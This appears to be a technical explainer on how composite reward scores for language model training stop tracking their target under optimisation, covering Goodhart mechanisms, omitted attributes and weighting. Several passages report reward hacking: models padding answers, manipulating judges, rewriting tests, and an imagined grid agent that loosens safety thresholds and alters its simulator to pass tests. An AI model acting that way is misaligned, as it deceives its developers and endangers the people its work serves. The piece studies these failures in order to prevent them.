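# Testing whether a composite score stays valid when a model is trained to maximise it

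## What a composite index is and how it can stop tracking its target

A composite index is a single number that a fixed rule computes from several measurements. Statisticians build such indices for things that nobody can measure directly. The Human Development Index, for example, combines figures on health, schooling and income into one score per country. Developers of language models build them for a similar reason. A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right, but not whether a patient got good advice. So a developer lists several features that good advice tends to have, decides how much each should count, and trains a model to raise the total. This improves the advice only if a high total still goes with good advice after the model has learned to raise it.

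### The parts of an index

The *target* is the outcome the developer cares about, here a patient getting the right advice. The *components*, x₁ to xₖ, are measurements that stand in for it. Each component has a *weight*, wᵢ, which sets how much it counts, and an *aggregation rule* turns the components into one number, the *index*. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

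In language model training, the components are often the items of a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria. A second language model, the *judge*, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the default way to combine these decisions.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model this way on medical questions. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, which the researchers weighted by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The score is the total weight of the criteria the judge finds met divided by the total weight of all the criteria, so it lies between 0 and 1. Pitfalls are worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns their weight by avoiding the error.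 Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, achieve the same effect by giving undesirable properties negative weights and awarding the absolute value of the weight to an answer that avoids the property.

Suppose a person writes that they have had chest pressure and an aching left arm for an hour. The checklist below is invented, but its weights come from Gunjal and colleagues.

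| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | met | missed |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 0.7 | missed | met |
| Lists signs that the condition is getting worse | 0.7 | missed | met |
| Explains how doctors test for a heart attack | 0.3 | missed | met |
| Explains how to lower the risk in future | 0.3 | missed | met |
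| Avoids recommending an unsafe medicine | 0.9 | met | met |
| Score (weight met ÷ 3.9) | | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The short answer might save the person's life, but it scores far lower. A weighted sum allows *compensation*, in which gains on some criteria make up for failure on another, and the weights determine how much gain is needed. Here, meeting one Important and one Optional criterion exactly offsets leaving out the ambulance. Trained models learn to exploit this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a medical model trained on a weighted sum came to cover more of the criteria, but its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by physicians' criteria not used in training.

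### How a model comes to maximise a score

A language model gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. This rule for turning prompts into answers is called a *policy*. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces some answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the *reward*), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question, had the judge score them, and updated the policy with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the others in its group. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy, so many small updates can lead a model to give answers that it would almost never have given at the start.

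*Best-of-n selection* draws n answers from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1, the result is an ordinary sample from the policy. As n grows, the method selects more strongly for whatever raises the score, so errors in the score matter here too, even though the model isn't trained.

Both methods apply *optimisation pressure*. Comparing amounts of it requires measuring how far the answers have moved, usually with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer drawn from the new policy, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that used to be rare. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers often train on the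 reward minus a constant times the KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard objective when the reward comes from human preferences.

For best-of-n selection, many papers compute the divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is close to the true divergence when each individual answer is unlikely to appear among the n samples.

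A more basic limitation of KL divergence is that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the index or the target. A tiny, well-aimed shift can also change behaviour a great deal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar effect on the score, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods.

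### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four mechanisms

Social scientists met the underlying problem long before anyone trained a language model. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity", the sort of pattern a central bank might steer by, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." In the popular wording, which dates from the 1990s, a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure." (The word "target" there means the thing people aim at, which for a trained model is the index.)

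*Campbell's law*, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, goes further than Goodhart's sentence by including damage to the thing measured as well as to the measure. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's example was the school achievement test, which can be a valuable indicator under normal teaching aimed at general competence. Once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching gets worse.

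Neither law explains how a measure stops tracking its target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on an earlier essay by Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together.

Selection on noise, which they call *regressional*, occurs whenever the index equals the target plus some error. Choosing the highest score means choosing partly for quality and partly for errors in the answer's favour. A judge that misreads criteria at random is enough to cause this, since the top-scoring medical answers will include more than their share of lucky misreadings. Gao and colleagues work out the size of the effect for the case in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gain in the target is then the gain in the index multiplied by

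Var(target) ÷ (Var(target) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, only half of any apparent gain is real. This shortfall is fairly harmless because the target still rises with the index.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Long-tailed discrepancies, where very large errors are rare but not negligible, favour the strong version. For a composite index, a rare, enormous scoring error is therefore more worrying than frequent small ones.

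The *extremal* mechanism concerns values that nobody saw when designing the index. Among ordinary answers, those with more safety warnings may be the more careful ones, but a patient reading an answer with forty warnings cannot find the one that matters. The index can fail at such values because the designer's simplification was accurate only in the middle of the range, or because the relationship between the index and its target changes, as when wind exceeds what a gauge can register. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to explain most cases in their experiments where the better measure of quality fell while the optimised score rose. They also saw policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

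A component can also correlate with the target without causing it. Answers that cite clinical guidelines may be better on average because well-informed writers both cite guidelines and give good advice. Training a model to add citations raises the component without improving the model's medical knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *causal* Goodhart. Unlike selection on noise and extreme values, it happens only when someone intervenes to change how the measurements arise, not when they choose among existing cases.

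The last mechanism involves *adversaries*, meaning other agents with their own goals. A company that knows which checklist a hospital uses to buy an advice model can tune its product to that checklist. The trained model might itself become an adversary by manipulating the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Four years later, Wang and colleagues list manipulating the judge and rewriting tests among the typical failure patterns, so a designer can no longer treat this mechanism as hypothetical.

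### Two senses of validity

People call an index valid in two senses. In the first, the index agrees with the target in data that nobody optimised. For example, if doctors rate a thousand ordinary answers, the answers with high index scores are mostly the ones the doctors rate as good. In the second, raising the index raises the target. A developer about to train a model on the index needs it to be valid in the second sense, but the available evidence nearly always supports only the first.

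A reward can rise while the goal it stands for gets worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a policy trained to control a car joining simulated motorway traffic from a slip road. The goal was short commutes and the reward was average speed, which usually go together. Policies with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Policies with larger networks earned more reward by stopping the car on the slip road. The many cars on the main road no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute also rose because the stopped car never reached its destination. The reward and the goal had a strong positive correlation in most of the settings studied, and that did not prevent failures of this sort.

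The arithmetic behind such cases is simple. Imagine that a medical model gives three types of answer. Half are curt, with an index of 0.3 and a 40% chance of containing the right advice. Another 49% are thorough, with an index of 0.7 and an 80% chance. The remaining 1% are padded with everything the checklist could reward; they score 0.9 and are right 20% of the time. Across these answers the correlation between the index and the chance of right advice is 0.92, which would satisfy most people who wanted to validate a checklist. Best-of-n selection then gives:

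| Candidates searched (n) | Average index | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 42% |

With four candidates, the search mostly replaces curt answers with thorough ones, which benefits patients. When there are a hundred, it usually finds a padded answer and selects it. Padded answers were too rare at the start to affect the correlation noticeably, but they determine the result when the search covers enough candidates. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the index still rises while the target falls.

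In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. This excludes rewards that were never related to the goal, and mediocre results that are no worse than the base policy's. It does not require the model to intend the outcome. Other writers use the term more loosely, for almost any behaviour that raises the score while degrading or bypassing what the developer wanted.

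Agreement between an index and its target in ordinary data justifies some optimisation near the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from that policy can guarantee some improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. The correlation alone does not establish how far optimisation can safely go. A stricter test is also hard to find. As Laidlaw and colleagues note, under an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues a proxy is safe from hacking only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward, but anyone who had such a copy would not need an index.

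### Three ways for an index to be wrong

An index can leave out part of its target. A checklist for medical advice might have no item on whether the patient can understand the answer. Clarity then effectively has a weight of zero, and a model can sacrifice it without lowering its score. Mahmoud and colleagues studied a rubric that left important kinds of failure unspecified. Even when a strong judge did the scoring during training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers without it preferred the original. Gao and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain conditions, such omissions lead to unlimited loss.

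An index can also include everything that matters but give the criteria the wrong relative weights, as in the ambulance example, where two lesser criteria could make up for the points lost on the ambulance.

Or a component may only be correlated with what it stands for, like citations with medical knowledge or speed with a short commute. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives this case a compact form:

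r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here r is the reward, q the true acceptability of an answer, s a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the data, and α, between 0 and 1, the degree of alignment. The paper includes a small example in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable answers, although the reward had looked predictive beforehand. A faulty judge also creates this problem. One of the most common errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting an answer that meets only half of a two-part criterion. When a judge does this, the component measures only something close to the criterion.

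Pan and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of these faults. They built nine faulty rewards across four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and a video game. By their tally, one of the four rewards with wrong weights led the policy to a low true reward, as did four of the other five, which replaced one measure with another, ignored part of the goal or measured only part of the road. These results suggest that wrong weights are the milder fault, but nine hand-built cases are few, and the tally understates the harm from wrong weights. In the video game, longer training on a misweighted reward that the tally counts as harmless also lowered the true reward.

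A composite index can have any of these three faults and still agree with its target in ordinary data. If the starting model almost never invents a drug dose, a checklist with no item on invented doses will agree with doctors' ratings just as well as a checklist that has one. The difference appears only after training leads the model to give exact-sounding doses, true or not, because they help satisfy some other criterion.

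## Listing what the target contains and the index leaves out

An index gives zero weight to anything it leaves out, so before setting the other weights, the developer needs to list everything the target depends on and mark the items the index does not measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens to the marked items when an optimiser maximises the index. Their model is abstract, but its proofs show what makes an omission dangerous, which helps the developer decide which items need attention.

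### A model of omission

The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each *attribute* that the target depends on. The target, U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The index depends on only J of these attributes (J < L) and rises with each of them.

Every attribute has a lower bound, the worst value it can take. A cost function, C, also limits the attributes. It rises with every attribute and must not exceed zero. C represents a shared resource such as money, time, space on a page or a reader's attention. Once that resource has run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

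Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimiser as a black box that moves through feasible states and eventually brings the index to its highest feasible value. It gives no weight to attributes that the index omits.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the optimiser settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute, k, were still above its lower bound at the final state, lowering it slightly would reduce the cost, which rises with every attribute, without changing the index, which does not depend on k. The optimiser could then raise some measured attribute, j, slightly without exceeding the original cost. The new state would be feasible and have a higher index, so the final state could not have been the maximum.

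The proof works for any amount of the resource that k uses, however small, because any saving is worth taking. It also doesn't use the assumption that the target rises with the measured attributes. The theorem therefore covers an index built entirely on correlates of the target, such as one that counts citations instead of measuring medical knowledge. If adding citations and getting the medicine right compete for the same effort, a complete optimiser puts all of it into citations.

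### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and the target is the sum of the four. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by requiring that A² + B² + C² + D² be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the index.

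This example sets every lower bound to 0 to get definite numbers. The system starts with a simple chronological feed, which is diverse and good for the community but earns little and leaves part of the resource unused. The table shows one path the optimiser could take.

| Stage | A, B, C, D | Resource used | Index (A + B) | Target (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 80 | 4 | 16 |
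| Spare resource used up | 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 100 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Target at its highest | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Target back where it began | 7, 7, 1, 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| Index at its highest | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first gains don't reduce diversity or well-being, because the optimiser is using spare resource. After that, it has to take resource from them. At first this still raises the target, because under a sum of squares an extra unit of an attribute uses more resource the higher the attribute already is, so a small reduction in C and D frees enough for a larger gain in A and B. Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), the same trade lowers the target, and the loss for each further gain in the index keeps growing. Raising the index by 0.14, from 14 to its maximum, lowers the target by 1.86.

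Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the rate at which it raises the target divided by the rate at which it raises the cost. At the start, the sensitivity of A and B is 0.25 and that of C and D is about 0.08, so the index contains the two attributes most worth improving. They also prove that optimising such an index raises the target near the starting state, provided the optimiser does not waste resources. The guarantee ends when the sensitivities become equal, which happens here at (5, 5, 5, 5). A sensible but incomplete index should therefore improve the target at first, so an early improvement is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

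Whether the final state counts as a failure depends on where the system began. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where the target is 12, maximising the same index leads to the same end point, where the target is 14.1. That is an improvement, but it is still well below 20, and the target still passes a peak on the way.

The number of omissions matters too. In this example, maximising an index that gives equal weight to m of the four attributes brings the target to 10√m, which is 10, 14.1, 17.3 or 20 for m = 1 to 4. The target starts at 16, so it still rises if the index leaves out one attribute but falls if it leaves out two.

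### When does omission do harm?

Theorem 1 leaves open whether the final state is bad, since the omitted attributes may matter so little that minimising them is the right thing to do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 adds a condition, *compactness*, under which the damage has no limit. For any chosen level of the target, consider the set of feasible states that reach at least that level. Compactness requires, loosely, that moving far enough in any direction leads out of this set, either because the resource runs out or because the target drops below the chosen level. If this holds at every level, maximising any incomplete index eventually pushes the target below any given value, provided some omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. Conversely, if compactness fails, this guarantee fails for some incomplete index. When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns,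 which make ever larger sacrifices of one attribute a poor exchange for gains in another.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of the same model, shows the mechanism in a smaller example. The target is x + y, the index is x alone, and the two attributes must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If y cannot go below 0, maximising the index gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. If y could fall to −10, x would rise by only 0.07, to 4.32, and the target would fall to −5.7.

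Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem only shows that harm would follow if the lower bounds were low enough, and in reality they may not be. Neth's example satisfies compactness, but if y cannot go below 0 and the system starts at (2, 2), optimising the index raises the target from 4 to 4.25. If the system starts at (3, 3), optimising the index lowers the target from 6 to 4.25.

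Theorem 2's compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every target that has a floor. If the target can never drop below some value, then every state reaches that value, and the set that must be compact contains every state the cost function allows, including states with arbitrarily negative attributes. That set is unbounded, so it is not compact. This is a serious restriction because many real targets have floors. For example, the probability that a patient gets the right advice cannot be less than zero, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it. Neth shows the problem by passing x + y through a function that maps it into the range from 0 to 1 while keeping the ranking of states the same. The optimiser does exactly what it did before and the outcome is just as bad, but compactness no longer holds.

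Neth proposes two other conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound in every feasible state where the target is at its highest. By Theorem 1, all the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds when the index is maximised, so under Minimal Balance that state cannot be the best one for the target. The condition is modest, and so is the conclusion, because a state that is not the best can still be better than the present one.

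*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Complete optimisation of the index then leaves the target lower than it was at the start. Checking this condition requires only ranking states against the starting state, without putting numbers on the target. For example, a developer who cannot say how much clarity is worth may still be confident that no amount of thoroughness would make up for advice that patients cannot understand at all.

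Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the recommendation example, Actual Balance fails because, with diversity at 0, the designers could still set the other three attributes to 5.77 each, for a target of 17.3, which beats the starting value of 16. The same is true with well-being at 0. Yet the target ends at 14.1, below its start, because the optimiser reduces both attributes to 0. It would be enough to require that every state with *all* the omitted attributes at their lower bounds be worse than the start, and the example meets this condition. A developer should therefore ask what would happen if the omitted attributes fell to their lower bounds together, as well as one at a time.

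These conditions are also easier to satisfy when the starting model is good, because it has more unmeasured quality to lose than a poor one. For example, if the recommendation system began at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), with a target of 19.5, Actual Balance would hold.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable value of the target minus its value when the index is at its maximum. *Actual proxy loss* is the target's starting value minus that final value. In the recommendation example, the ideal loss is 5.9. The actual loss is 1.9 from the start at (2, 2, 6, 6) and −2.1, a gain, from (1, 1, 5, 5). Ideal proxy loss is the upper limit on how much target value is worth giving up to find and maximise the true target. The same reasoning applies to a single missing component. Adding diversity to the index would raise the target's final value from 14.1 to 17.3,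 so measuring diversity is worthwhile if it takes up less than 3.2 units of the target.

### An index with nothing missing

A complete list does not necessarily remove the danger. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied indices that rise with every attribute the target depends on but trade the attributes off at different rates than the target does. They call an index *η-catastrophic* if the expected value of the target ends at or below η as the optimiser's power grows without limit, whatever the starting distribution and method of optimisation.

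Their condition concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. When the attributes have limited ranges, an η-catastrophic index of this complete kind exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a target value of η or less. The condition is necessary because an index that rises with every attribute can reach its maximum only on the frontier; anywhere else, some change would raise it further. Cross and colleagues show that the condition is also sufficient by constructing, for any point on the frontier, an index that rises with every attribute and has its maximum only at that point.

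One example is an automated restaurant manager whose goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but reduce the number of meals. An index can rise with both quantities and still be highest when the manager serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum.

In the recommendation example, the worst points on the frontier put the whole resource into one attribute, which leaves the target at 10. A plain weighted sum can move the target part of the way towards that value. If an index covers all four attributes but counts revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others, optimisation ends with the target at 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 reached by the index that ignored diversity and well-being. If revenue counts only twice as heavily, the target ends at 18.9, so moderate errors in the weights do little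 harm here.

Cross and colleagues prove that such indices exist, but they make clear that the proof does not show how likely a developer is to end up with one. Estimating that would require assumptions about which indices a development process tends to produce. The worst case, in which optimisation takes the target to its lowest value in any feasible state, also requires a feasible region with a shape they describe as possible but "not terribly natural". In practice, the theorem gives developers a reason to check whether every combination of the attributes on the efficient frontier would be acceptable. If it would, a complete index cannot do much damage, whatever its weights. Medical advice fails this check because an answer can be as thorough as possible but impossible to follow.

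The same paper shows that an index can agree closely with its target on almost all randomly sampled states and still be catastrophic. Such an index exists for any nonzero tolerance on the difference between the two and any nonzero rate of exceptions. It matches the target closely except for a spike at the worst state, which is too narrow for the sampling to find. Cross and colleagues concede that this index is artificial. The padded answers described earlier, which made up 1% of the starting model's output, are a less extreme case of the same problem.

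### What the models leave out

All the results about omitted attributes concern the end of optimisation, so a developer cannot use them to predict whether the target will start to fall after a hundred training steps or a million. Neth points out that any claim about speed would need assumptions about the optimiser's path, which are deliberately left out of the model.

Real training also stops short of the maximum, and a language model starts with habits from earlier training that affect what the index omits. A penalty on KL divergence helps to preserve these habits. Wang and Huang (2026) allow for this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their version of the theory, a model divides a fixed budget of effort among the attributes, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if a measured attribute had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an omitted one had the weight (1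 − λ)w, where w is the attribute's weight in the target and r is its weight in the index. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the index drives behaviour in place of the target. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

They prove that omitted attributes receive less effort than is best for the target, though not necessarily zero. The recommendation example fits their model if the effort spent on an attribute is the square of its level. With λ at 0.5, optimisation ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2) and the target reaches 19.0, nearly its maximum. With λ at 0.9, the target ends at 15.5, slightly below its starting value. An incomplete index can therefore be useful for a model that already tends to do what the developer wants, but the benefit disappears as the index gets more weight.

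Uncertainty is also missing. Neth suggests reading each attribute as an expected value, but then the target cannot depend on whether attributes occur together. If half of a model's answers are accurate but unintelligible and the other half are clear but wrong, average accuracy and average clarity are both middling, but no patient gets useful advice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also leave for later work the problem of combining the preferences of several people, who may disagree about which attributes belong on the list.

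The assumption that matters most for drawing up a list is that all the attributes compete. In Theorem 1, the optimiser lowers an omitted attribute because this frees resources it can use elsewhere. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises, economists who study workers with several tasks call tasks *substitutes* if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and *complements* if it makes it easier. When the same work produces two attributes, lowering one may gain the optimiser nothing. In Wang and Huang's example, reasoning effort improves both accuracy and coherence, so optimising an index that covers only accuracy also improves coherence. They add that this reduces the problem without removing it, because some omitted attributes will be only loosely tied to anything the index measures.

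For a language model, the shared resource is often the length of the answer or the reader's attention. Whether an omitted attribute competes for it is partly an empirical question, so developers should not assume that it does or that it doesn't.

### Drawing up the list

People are poor at listing what they care about, even when the decision is their own. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives and ticked those that mattered to them. The 62 students who properly completed the exercise ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, 7.6 of which were not on their own lists. 71% of students had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest.

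In another of the studies, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through, and still missed more than half. They later rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9. Those they had missed averaged 6.8, against 7.4 for those they had thought of. A decoy the researchers had added averaged only 2.9, so the students were not approving everything they were shown. None of them was designing an index for a model, and specialists working as a team may do better. But a developer who has written a list alone has little reason to trust a feeling that it is complete.

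A second paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), tested ways to help people list their objectives. Giving people the names of categories to think about produced longer lists of no lower quality, as did warning them that important objectives were missing while challenging them to do better. Other aids, such as sample objectives, helped less. Bond and colleagues attribute the omissions to people considering too narrow a range of objectives and thinking too shallowly within that range.

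Together with the theory, these findings suggest the following procedure.

1. **Write the list before looking at the index.** Ask several people to do this separately, including some who will live with the results. For medical advice that means patients as well as doctors. Each person lists whatever would make the outcome better or worse, whether or not anyone knows how to measure it.

2. **Ask again, with categories and a warning.** Useful categories for medical advice might be what the patient needs to know, what they can understand, what they can act on, and what could go wrong later. Tell people that their lists are missing something important, which will nearly always be true.

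3. **Merge the lists and have everyone mark the result.** People recognise many objectives that they fail to recall. If the model uses tools, add items about how the tools work together. Wang and Huang note that the number of possible interactions grows with the number of pairs, so ten tools give up to 45.

4. **Find out what the index really measures.** A component's name is not enough, since a judge may respond only to part of a criterion. Take a good answer, make it worse on one item while changing as little else as possible, and score it again. If the score stays the same across a range of such edits, mark the item as omitted. Wang and Huang recommend experiments of this kind when the scoring model's internal workings are not available.

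5. **For each omitted item, ask what a model could gain by giving it up.** This is the step in the proof of Theorem 1 where lowering one attribute pays for raising another. An item that takes up space, effort or attention that some component could use is at risk. An item that comes from the same work as a component is safer.

6. **Imagine the item at its worst.** Ask whether any improvement in the measured components could make up for that, compared with what the starting model already does. If the answer is no, Actual Balance holds for that item. Then ask the same question about several omitted items failing together.

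7. **Decide what to do about each item and record the reason.** The choices are to add a component, to watch the item with a measurement that plays no part in training, or to accept the risk. An item that is both at risk and impossible to make up for should not fall into the last group.

Part of such a list for the chest-pain checklist might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Omitted item | What a model could gain by giving it up | Could other gains make up for its worst value? | Decision |
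|---|---|---|---|
| The patient can understand the answer | Room to cover more criteria | No | Add a component |
| Any doses given are true | Exact-sounding detail that helps to satisfy other criteria | No | Add a component |
| The urgent step comes first | Freedom to put other material at the top | No | Add a component |
| The patient follows the advice | Time spent on persuasion | No | Watch, since it happens after the answer |
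| The tone is warm | A few words | Yes | Accept |

The list will always be incomplete. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that designers can usually patch a failure once they identify it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A careful list might have included the thresholds, and perhaps the simulator, but a more capable agent has more options than its designers can think of.

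Marklund and colleagues also prove that a fixed objective based on outcomes needs an impractically large amount of information to be safe when a sufficiently capable agent pursues it. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the rest. The weaker observation about patching is enough reason for developers to revisit the list whenever training reveals behaviour that nobody had listed. Since some omissions will stay unknown until then, developers also need ways to change the index or stop optimising it once the target begins to fall.

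## Setting the weights

After choosing the components, a developer has to give each one a weight. The usual method is to judge how important each component is and turn that judgement into a number, as Gunjal and colleagues did when they gave Essential criteria 1.0 and Optional ones 0.3. During optimisation, a component's weight determines how much the composite score rises when that component improves. Training therefore favours the components that add the most to the score per unit of effort, whatever the designer meant by "important".

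### Weights as prices

Suppose that raising component i by xᵢ uses up cᵢxᵢ² of a fixed budget, B. Squaring xᵢ makes each further gain dearer than the last, and cᵢ is larger for components that are harder to move. The optimiser's problem is to

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ² ≤ B.

A small increase in xᵢ raises the index at the rate wᵢ and uses up the budget at the rate 2cᵢxᵢ. At the maximum, the ratio of these two rates must be the same for every component. Otherwise the optimiser could gain by moving some budget from a component with a low ratio to one with a high ratio. Setting the ratios equal gives

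xᵢ ∝ wᵢ/cᵢ.

Each component then adds wᵢxᵢ to the index, which is proportional to wᵢ²/cᵢ.

In this example, a score has two components, one of which takes ten times as much effort to move as the other (c = 10 and c = 1), and total effort is limited to 110. The easier component might be the number of guidelines an answer cites, and the harder one the quality of its medical reasoning. Only the harder one counts towards the target.

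| Weights (cheap, costly) | Cheap component | Costly component (the target) | Share of the index from the cheap component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 91% |
| 1, 3 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 53% |
| 1, 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0% |

With equal weights, 10/11 of the index gain comes from the easier-to-raise component, and the target reaches less than a third of its possible value. Even if the weight on the harder-to-raise component is tripled, more than half of the gain still comes from the easier one. The target can also fall below its starting value. For example, a model that begins with the easier component at 2 and the harder one at 3 has an index of 5 under equal weights. Maximising the index raises it to 11 but lowers the target from 3 to 1.

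If the target is a weighted sum of the same components, Σ vᵢxᵢ, the best weights are wᵢ = vᵢ however hard each component is to improve, so difficulty alone is no reason to raise a weight. Difficulty matters because it determines how much a wrong weight distorts the result. Setting a weight too high attracts much more extra effort if the component is easy to improve than if it is hard. A developer with limited time should therefore check the weights on the easiest components first.

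The ratio wᵢ/wⱼ is the number of units of component j that make up for losing one unit of component i. People who rate a criterion as very important often mean something else, such as that nothing could make up for leaving it out. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that weights in a weighted sum are rates of exchange, even when the designer chose them as measures of importance. It is therefore better to ask doctors how many extra warning signs an answer would have to list before they would accept a vaguer instruction about the ambulance. If they say that no number would be enough, a weighted sum cannot express their view.

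### The multitask problem

Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed contracts that pay a worker partly by results when the job has several tasks, some harder to measure than others. Schoolteachers paid by test scores are the standard example, because they also teach things the tests don't cover.

Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. Let v₁ and v₂ be the value to the employer of a little more of each, and let d be the amount of the second task that the worker gives up for each extra unit of the first. If the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income, the best rate of pay for the first task is

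w₁ = v₁ − d·v₂.

The best rate equals the measured task's own value, v₁, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the displaced work is worth more than the measured work, the employer should pay a flat wage. If the tasks help each other, d is negative and the employer should pay more than v₁. In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, a noisier measurement lowers the rate further, because a risk-averse worker wants compensation for the added risk. That part of the argument doesn't carry over directly to a language model.

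The displacement argument carries over, and it applies to the overall size of the weights as well as their ratios. Doubling every weight changes nothing when the budget is fixed, but in training with a penalty on KL divergence it has the same effect as halving the penalty, which weakens the protection for good behaviour that no component rewards. If an omitted attribute is valuable and competes with the components, the developer should lower the weights on those components or raise the penalty.

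### Nominal weight and actual influence

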